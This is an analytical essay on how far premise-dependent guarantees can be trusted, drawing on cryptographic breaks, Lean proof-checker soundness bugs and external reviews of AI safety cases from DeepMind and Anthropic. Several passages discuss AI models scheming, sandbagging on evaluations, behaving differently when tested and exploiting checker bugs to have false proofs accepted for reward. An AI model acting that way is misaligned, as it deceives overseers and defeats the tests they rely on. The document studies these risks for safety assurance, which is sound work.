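When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. It then encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Jakob Jonsson had already proved the encryption method secure, assuming that no packet number repeats under the same key.

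In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make the packet numbers repeat. The laptop installs the key when it receives the third message, then replies with the fourth. If an attacker blocks the fourth, the router sends the third again, and the laptop installs the same key a second time and restarts its packet numbers. It then scrambles two different packets with the same stream of bits, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one can work out the other. Nearly every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some form of the attack.

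Both theorems are still true. The attacker never learns the key, and the handshake still confirms who is taking part. But the handshake proof used a model that left out key installation, so nobody had shown that the handshake met the encryption proof's assumptions. Manufacturers changed their devices so that they would not reinstall a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues proved the patched protocol secure in a model that includes key installation.

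### SIDH and a false hardness premise

David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH in 2011 as a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper has a quantum computer. Each person takes a secret path from a public elliptic curve to another curve and publishes the curve where the path ends. Finding a path between two given curves is very hard. But for both to arrive at the same secret, each must also publish where their path takes certain agreed points.

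The security argument therefore assumed that nobody could recover the secret from the final curve and the extra points together. In July 2022 the US standards agency, NIST, moved SIKE, a scheme built on SIDH, into a further round of its competition for quantum-resistant standards. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core, using the extra points and a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997.

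The reduction was valid, but its premise was false. People had also been too confident in the premise, because much of the evidence for it came from failed attempts to solve the path problem *without* the extra points. That problem is still unsolved. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that the points helped attackers against some variants of the scheme, which was a warning that the problem might be easier with the points than without them.

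### Structured lattices in November 2026

Lattice cryptography relies on a puzzle called learning with errors. Someone publishes many linear equations in a few hundred secret numbers, but each equation is off by a small random amount. Without these errors, a student could solve the equations by elimination. In the unstructured version, all the coefficients are independent. In the structured version, a fixed algebraic pattern produces most of the coefficients from a few of them, which makes keys much smaller.

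Two NIST standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices, which have an algebraic pattern. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM. The most practical attacks ignore the pattern, so users have relied on the premise that it gives attackers no real help.

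On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit the pattern. Unreleased Claude models found it, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a review group of cryptographers, gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

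n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected.

The formula alone doesn't show whether the attack is practical. ML-KEM has n = 256, so log₂ n is 8, and 256⁸ is 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of large ordinary computers. But if poly(k) were 16, the total would be 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimates that even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical.

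The results therefore refute a claim about what happens as n grows, but not the claim that nobody can break ML-KEM at n = 256. A deployed system needs only the second claim to hold, but people believed it partly because they believed the first. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and says the key question is whether improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. On December 3, NIST said it remained confident in the standards.

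The same release strengthened the case for *unstructured* lattices. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system. Anthropic also said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices.

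A failed search for weaknesses should be more reassuring the more likely it was to succeed. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a scheme has a serious weakness. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a weakness, its failure lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 1%. If the search had only a 30% chance, the estimate falls to about 7%. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

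A more general premise, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has also failed. It holds, roughly, that no algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than by trying exponentially many possibilities, and theorists have proved many results that assume it. CIRG mentions that OpenAI has refuted the hypothesis, and that researchers have used the refutation to find slightly faster ways for ordinary computers to attack structured lattices.

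### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, questioned the value of these theorems long before SIDH was broken. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to a system's security. They thought the word "proof" misled people and preferred the term "reductionist argument".

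One objection concerns how much security a reduction loses. Suppose the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps to solve, but the reduction turns a successful attack into a solution only once in 2⁴⁰ tries. An attack that took 2⁸⁸ steps would then solve the problem in about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is consistent with the problem's assumed difficulty. The theorem therefore rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2⁸⁸ steps, roughly a trillionth of the number needed to solve the hard problem. Designers often choose key sizes as if the reduction lost nothing.

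Koblitz and Menezes also pointed out that published proofs contain mistakes. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed a widely used method of preparing messages for encryption, and Victor Shoup found a gap in its security proof only in 2001. Other cryptographers repaired the proof for the case that mattered most in practice, with a weaker bound. In 2005 Menezes found an error in the proof for HMQV, a protocol for agreeing on keys. Its designer, Hugo Krawczyk, had dropped a safety check that the proof seemed to make unnecessary, and Menezes showed that dropping the check allowed some attacks. A mistaken proof can therefore do more harm than no proof if it leads designers to remove safeguards.

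Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt "ridiculous" to answer such claims, and accused Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding what theoretical cryptography had achieved. Defenders also argue that reductions are useful in practice, because designers have to state exactly what they assume in order to write one, and cryptanalysts can then concentrate on a few hard problems instead of studying every new scheme from scratch.

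This is a good defense of reductions as a research tool. Jonsson's theorem stated the condition that Vanhoef and Piessens learned to violate, and anyone who wanted to break SIDH knew which problem to work on. But it doesn't answer the complaint as it applies to people who rely on a scheme. A company that chose SIKE for its security proof would have learned from the theorem what could go wrong but not how likely it was.

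### The proof checker as a premise

Machine checking removes most mistakes in proofs if the checker is sound. Ordinary testing is a poor way to establish soundness. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer never considered that an error was possible.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel dropped part of a definition before checking it, so a proof could hide nonsense there. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within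 an hour, and a patched version came out the same day, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The quick repair doesn't show how long the bug had existed.

Kumar's proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. The proof's invalid content was in a place that Lean's kernel did not check, and in a form that the old nanoda accepted. The current version of nanoda no longer had the bug.

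Lean's release notes from July to September describe at least eight soundness bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) covers one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) adds three to that one and Kumar's, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. Five of the eight show how much a second check can help:

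| Release with the fix | Fault | Did another check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | A definition could contain an undefined variable | Yes, rechecking the proof in a separate process |
| July 28 | The kernel dropped part of a definition unchecked | Only an up-to-date nanoda |
| September 14 | Stored answers about which expressions were equal depended on the order of earlier questions | Yes, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
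| September 14 | A skipped test let a proof extract data that it should not have had | No, nanoda accepted the bogus proof too |
| September 14 | A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime overflowed | Yes, any checker not built on that runtime |

On July 30, Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubted that independent checkers were worth the effort. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Selsam's searches soon turned up several, but these came from people looking for faults in the kernel, and the fourth row of the table shows that two independently written programs can contain the same mistake. Someone who wants a false proof accepted can also search for one that passes both checkers, as Kumar's proof did. Multiplying the checkers' separate error rates would therefore give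 too much confidence.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in how Lean handled pieces of text, which the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The firm used the fault to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with the blue checkmarks that normally indicate a correct one.

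Lean's developers responded by checking the proof checkers themselves. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced four additional kernels, including con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code that would let it accept a contradiction. The proof still assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, and it was checked by the official kernel, so a sufficiently unlucky bug in that kernel could undermine it. Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, the part that failed in the lean-zip test. To reduce that dependence, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the November proof of the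 Riemann hypothesis with both versions, the official kernel and several other checkers.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, now includes 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen checkers reject all 97, and nine accept at least one. A perfect score is reassuring only for kinds of mistake that someone has already turned into a test. Kumar's disproof would have passed before anyone added it to the tests.

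None of the five bugs in the table affects ordinary work by an honest author, because each requires deliberately constructed input. They matter when the author is untrusted, which could include an AI system rewarded for every proof the checker accepts. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

### Why the record gives no failure rate

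Breitner recalls that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. Then AI models became good at finding them, and the number jumped. The earlier record had looked clean partly because the searches were weaker, since there is no reason to think that the kernel had suddenly become worse.

The same problem affects any estimate of how often proved schemes fail. Newspapers report it when a widely used scheme breaks, but nobody keeps a list of all the proved schemes that still work. Three known failures would therefore mean a rate of 3% if there were 100 schemes, but 0.03% if there were 10,000. Even with a complete list, a scheme that nobody has broken may be sound or may have attracted little attention, and SIDH would have counted as a success for the eleven years before it was broken.

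NIST's competition comes closer to a fair sample, because NIST fixed the list of candidates before anyone knew which would fail. It accepted 69 for the first round in 2017, and cryptanalysts have since broken many of them, including SIKE and Rainbow. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the final group before Ward Beullens broke its smallest version in 2022 with a weekend of computing on a laptop. But new proposals probably fail more often than schemes in long use, and not every candidate came with a comparable proof. The failure rate also would not transfer to AI systems. Thousands of people try to refute a popular hardness premise, and one successful attack is enough to refute it. A premise such as P3, that the assistant does not behave differently when tested, gets far less scrutiny and is much harder to refute.

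### What cryptographers do about doubtful premises

Without a failure rate, cryptographers can still arrange their systems so that no single premise has to hold. In a hybrid scheme, two devices agree on one key by each of two methods, then combine the results into the key they actually use. If the combining step is sound, an attacker has to break both methods. Instead of

A1 ⟹ S

the designer has

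(A1 or A2) ⟹ S

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that one method's premise is false and a 5% chance that the other's is. The chance that both are false is at most 5%, or 0.5% if the two are independent.

In a 2019 experiment, Google and Cloudflare used a hybrid of this kind, which combined SIKE with an established elliptic-curve method. When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE three years later, the older method still protected the experiment's traffic. It would not protect that traffic against a large quantum computer, which could break elliptic curves. Combining ML-KEM with the same elliptic-curve method has the same weakness, because only ML-KEM would then protect against a quantum attack. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids whose parts rest on different mathematical foundations, and urges NIST to standardize a wider range of schemes even if some are less efficient. In 2025, NIST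 had already selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

CIRG also advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support. ML-KEM reaches its higher levels by increasing k while keeping n at 256. Since k appears in the exponent of the new attack's running time, increasing it should slow that attack too.

Another precaution is to make each scheme easy to replace. This doesn't require anyone to predict which premise will fail, but it works only if people learn of the failure in time and make the change carefully. For now, Ryan advises users of the lattice standards to do nothing, because a mistake in a hurried change is a bigger risk than the new attack. Replacing a scheme also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded, because they can keep the copies until the old scheme fails and read them then.

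A developer could apply both precautions to the assistant. Its theorem depends on all of P1, P2 and P3, so a hybrid would need a second guarantee that doesn't depend on P3, such as a limit on the assistant's abilities that holds however it behaves. Making the assistant easy to withdraw would let the developer stop further harm once someone noticed a problem, but not recall any instructions for making a poison that the assistant had already given out.

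## How people judge safety arguments, and reviews of real ones

Attackers don't constantly test safety cases as they do cryptographic schemes, so confidence in a safety case's premises depends mostly on reviewers looking for mistakes in the argument.

### How reviewers become confident

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2025), Simon Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Assurance cases include safety cases and arguments about other properties, such as security. The interviewees' most common methods for gaining confidence were peer review, checklists and looking for defeaters. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a step or claim in a safety case if it held. For example, "The harm checker can't read Welsh" would be a defeater for P2, the premise that the checker misses nothing. The practitioners preferred these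 methods to numerical ones, which they considered subjective and hard to trust. Interviews can't show whether the practitioners' confidence is justified.

Researchers can measure how well reviewers find flaws by planting some and counting how many they catch. The best-known experiments used medical papers. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors planted in a paper, and that training them made little difference. At that rate, six reviewers working independently would all miss a given error about 13% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same subtle errors. Reviewers of safety cases often have more time and can question the developer, so they may do better, but this would need to be tested with a similar experiment.

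In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined published numerical techniques for combining confidence in the parts of a safety argument into confidence in the whole. The inventors had mostly supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway found other examples that gave implausible answers, though these don't show how often the techniques go wrong. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system.

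A newer technique shows how a number can mislead. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, divide an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

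Eight pieces of evidence for a claim and none against it give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. P3, the premise that the assistant does not behave differently when tested, has no evidence either way, so its uncertainty is 1. To get a single probability, people usually count half of the uncertainty as belief, which gives P3 50%. If the theorem depended only on P3, and the assistant had a 30% chance of being safe if P3 were false, the total probability formula would give a 65% chance that the assistant is safe. The 50% comes from a convention rather than from evidence about P3, so the result only looks like moderate support for safety.

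Herd and colleagues reduce this danger by keeping the uncertainty visible. They also let safety-case writers treat a goal with an assumption as a conditional claim, "S given A", and carry the condition up to the top-level claim. This suits a theorem well, because executives who read only the conclusion would still see what it assumes.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method puts the argument before the numbers. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The person making the argument divides the top-level claim into subclaims, supports these with evidence and justifies every step.

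Some of the justification can come from what the method calls theories, which explain why a certain kind of argument works and what conditions it needs. For example, a theory of random testing would explain why 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1% if the tests resemble real use. Authors could reuse the theory in many safety cases, and reviewers would only need to check whether its conditions hold in each one. A published theorem can serve as a theory in this sense, with its premises as the conditions.

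Authors and reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and respond to each by finding more evidence, changing the system or weakening the claim. Any defeater they can't resolve becomes a residual doubt, which the author may leave only after assessing the risk and explaining why it is acceptable. If a premise can't be checked, doubt about it can at best be handled as a residual doubt.

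Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence with confirmation measures, which compare how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose an assistant that can't conceal its behavior has a 95% chance of passing a test, and one that can has an 80% chance. Passing the test then multiplies the odds that the assistant can't conceal its behavior by only 1.19. A reviewer who was 90% sure before the test would be 91% sure after it, so the test would account for very little of the reviewer's final confidence.

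### Seven components at 99.3%

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a template for arguing that an AI system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They took a fragment with seven components and asked how confident a reviewer must be in each to be 95% confident in the fragment's claim.

The two earlier ways of combining premises give almost the same answer here. If the reviewer adds the doubts, each of the seven components can have a seventh of the 5% total doubt, so the reviewer needs 99.29% confidence in each. Multiplying the probabilities, as if the components were independent, gives 99.27%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect 99.3% confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components.

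By the same arithmetic, a proof can help very little. Suppose a machine-checked proof removed all doubt about one of the seven components. The 5% of allowed doubt would then cover six components, so each would need 99.17% confidence instead of 99.29%. A proof makes a large difference only if it replaces many doubtful components without adding as many doubtful premises.

The calculation applies to arguments in which every component must be true. If a company had two independent arguments, each sufficient by itself, 78% confidence in each would give 95% overall. Barrett, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that arguments structured this way might support higher confidence, and leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require.

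Barrett, Fox and colleagues also propose a way to estimate confidence in the components. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and reasons separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. Their version uses language models as the experts, so that other people can rerun the panel and read its reasoning. The estimates could still be wrong. Models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

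Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have come true 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in the next one. A panel that judges AI safety cases has no such record, whether its members are people or models. Barrett, Fox and colleagues concede that credible numbers are very hard to get, but think trying to produce them improves the safety case, partly by helping developers decide which defeaters to investigate first.

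### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this safety case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers, who had little contact with DeepMind, each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

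The argument has a simple logical core:

severe harm ⟹ (top human-level stealth **and** situational awareness)

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. If the premise is true, a model that lacks *either* ability can't cause severe harm. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both and concluded that it lacked what it would need. The argument could therefore still work if one set of tests was wrong, but not if the premise was. It might also fail if the model was sandbagging, because it could deliberately do badly on both sets of tests.

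The reviewers found that DeepMind had given little support for the premise. DeepMind said that "threat modelling and examples" showed that oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from causing severe harm, but the paper contained only a short analogy with human employees. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus, but the reviewers thought the sources showed at most that this ability matters for safety, not that severe harm requires it.

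They also offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as a threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could object that both incidents were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate harm by a scheming model. But a scheming model might make a similar change on purpose, and ordinary controls would be no better at stopping it. The model would need to avoid suspicion only until the change took effect.

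The safety case never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a threshold. They chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. In other work, DeepMind had said that society should decide what counts as severe. The safety case also didn't specify whether "AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It was meant to cover successor models for up to four months, but it relied on models lacking certain abilities, and developers would be working to improve some of those abilities during that time.

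The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in actual use. They gave no numerical confirmation measures because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise but found its outputs "not directly useful". This reservation about the numerical side of Assurance 2.0 is notable because one of the method's inventors was on the team.

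A review like this can show that an argument has gaps, but not that the system is dangerous. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They held the paper to the standard for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the paper to make one. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, without which they could not have found most of these problems.

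### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had more access to the developer. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, starting with a pilot report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". The reviewers read an unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions. For each major claim, they rated the reasoning and the information behind it separately from how much they agreed with it. They agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning. They were uncertain about a claim close to P3, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to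 hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. They worried that the model might recognize tests, and that the main evidence of its limited abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's staff.

In answer to METR's questions, Anthropic said that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the results suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems. METR also found an unlisted premise. Anthropic wanted its assessment to cover similar future models, but METR pointed out that part of it would be much weaker if another major AI developer used Claude at scale with less thorough safeguards.

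METR's confidence depended partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent failures, but much weaker evidence against rare or deliberate ones. People have wrongly relied on a clean record before. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that people working on the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. METR at least disclosed its reliance on the record, so readers can adjust for that.

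In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different argument, that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Again it agreed with the conclusion, but this time it found the report's evidence inadequate. The staff survey had too few respondents and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

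METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) shows a similar split. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Reviewers have had varying amounts of information. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's. But giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment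 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

The report behind these later reviews, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), states most of its claims about misalignment as likelihoods. It claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and supports this with four subclaims, each concluding that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are not all open to the same mistake. Experience with earlier models, for example, is reassuring only if Anthropic's tests would have caught misalignment in those models.

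### Writing the safety case too late

Some critics think reviewers can do little with a document that developers write just before release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers develop a safety case alongside the system and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues find that most work on AI safety cases focuses on the release decision and the absence of bad behavior in tests.

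Feakins and colleagues also question the usual justification for AI safety cases, which is that other industries have used safety cases successfully. That record supports AI safety cases only if they keep the methods that made the earlier ones work. Feakins and colleagues point, for instance, to the claim in a published template that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". The template includes evidence for this claim but no argument connecting the evidence to it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues used the same template for their calculation.

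The critique identifies real differences, but it doesn't measure whether the traditional methods would predict AI failures any better. The Nimrod inquiry shows that even an established industry can produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that only confirms what everybody already believes.

AI could make safety cases easier to produce. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that writing a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system. But if an AI writes the case, perhaps nobody understands the system. They propose that executives state what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if something changed, and revise their view. They tried the approach on an imaginary robotics company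 and devised tests for its executives, but have not yet given the tests to anyone.

### What carries over to theorems

The DeepMind and Anthropic arguments rest mainly on evaluations. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why this is typical in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Traditional engineers start from a precise specification and can use deductive arguments, sometimes with formal proofs. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they rely more on tests and statistical inference.

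A theorem would remove some of the reviewers' objections. Nobody would have to judge how strongly the assistant's premises support the bound of 0.1%, because the proof shows that the bound holds if the premises do. The objection that tests are weak evidence about actual use would still apply to P1 and P3, and the problems with definitions would all remain. "Harmful output" needs a definition as much as "severe harm" does, and the assistant's theorem also would not cover tools and memory if its model of the system left them out.

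Formal premises could be easier to review because they are written down, whereas METR had to find an unstated premise about other developers for itself. They could also be harder to review. The DeepMind reviewers could challenge a premise about stealth with examples from the news because it was in ordinary language, but few people could do the same for the stability premise in the debate theorem. None of the reviews tested whether people find more faults in formal premises than in informal ones, or whether the word "proved" makes people look less carefully.

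### Whether companies will make high-assurance cases

Some researchers doubt that AI companies will produce high-assurance safety cases, meaning ones that put the risk of an existential catastrophe at, say, 0.25% or less, for the systems that most need them. For an AI system that outperforms top human experts, the company would have to show that even the most capable governments couldn't steal it and that it wasn't scheming. These researchers think companies are unlikely to be able to show either within a few years. They expect companies to proceed without such a safety case, because a long pause would let competitors overtake them. Even a relatively responsible company might reasonably decide that stopping would let less careful companies take the lead.

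The timing of METR's reviews gives the sceptics some support. Opus 4.6 was already in public use when METR found weaknesses in the arguments for its safety, so those findings couldn't have affected the original release. However, Anthropic says that it and other companies have signed a White House accord that commits them to working with external auditors or evaluators. That should make bad arguments harder to hide, but agreeing to work with auditors doesn't commit a company to withholding a system when the auditors are unconvinced.

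Another reply is that safety cases are useful even when they fail, as when the debate sketch helped find open problems. Critics worry that writing one encourages developers to argue for a conclusion when they should be collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't make the evidence easier to find or give a company a reason to stop if it can't find enough.

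A proof of containment might supply some of the missing assurance. Suppose that very favorable evidence had reduced the probability of scheming to 3%, and that a scheming system would cause a catastrophe unless something contained it. The company would have to cut the risk from scheming by a factor of twelve to bring it down to 0.25%. The proof could do this if reviewers were about 92% confident that its premises would hold against a scheming system. That is far less than the 99.3% in the seven-component example, but the system itself would be searching for a false premise, as OpenAI's agents did when they found the flaw in the package registry.

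## How to report premises and which ones need evidence

Reviewers can challenge a premise only if they know about it. Safety engineers, programmers and drug regulators have developed ways to set out premises for others to examine, and a report on a conditional guarantee can borrow from all of them.

### Existing ways to report premises

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. A rectangle contains a claim, a circle refers to evidence, and an oval marked "A" contains an assumption. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a claim or a step of reasoning applies to the whole argument below that point. In one of the standard's examples, engineers argue that they have eliminated all hazards, assuming that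 they have identified every credible hazard.

The diagram shows how much of the argument depends on an assumption, but not how likely the assumption is to be true or how far from the truth it could be. Authors can also misuse the oval, which marks an assumption, to avoid finding evidence. P2, the premise that the harm checker misses nothing, can be partly checked, so it belongs in a rectangle, as a claim with evidence below it. If the evidence isn't ready, the author can add a small diamond to show that the claim still lacks a supporting argument.

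The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, publish their assumptions in plain language. *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other assumptions, the correctness of about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and of about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The developers also specify which theorem needs which assumption. Only the proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can escape. They state that this assumption is false because the model leaves out timing, so the proof covers only the channels in the model. They also explain how users can satisfy other assumptions. For example, some devices can write directly to memory and overwrite the kernel, so users must either leave them out or verify the software that controls them.

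seL4's users can also check whether the list is complete. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, every piece of C code in the kernel's main file has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or never runs.

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used to prove earlier theorems it relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that a finished proof should normally show at most three standard axioms. A gap in the proof appears as an extra axiom, as does a calculation by compiled code that the kernel did not check. Trail of Bits constructed a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had the usual blue checkmarks, but this command revealed an extra axiom.

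However, the command doesn't list conditions in the theorem's own statement. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2022), Yakov Pechersky gives a theorem that if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4. The proof is valid, and the command reports no axioms. If someone wrote the assistant's theorem in Lean, P1, P2 and P3 would probably be conditions of this kind, so the command would list none of them.

### An audit of a published guarantee

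The verification of SP1 Hypercube shows how much a list of assumptions can leave out. SP1 Hypercube runs other programs and produces cryptographic proofs that it ran them correctly. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 of the system's machine instructions in Lean. The announcement listed assumptions and limitations, but Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, went through the theorems and found complete, correct proofs for only 51 of the 62 instructions.

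| Problem | Instructions affected | Would `#print axioms` reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is unfinished | 6 | Yes |
| There is no theorem | 3 | No |
| Two premises contradict each other | 1 | No |
| A premise excludes valid inputs | 1 | No |

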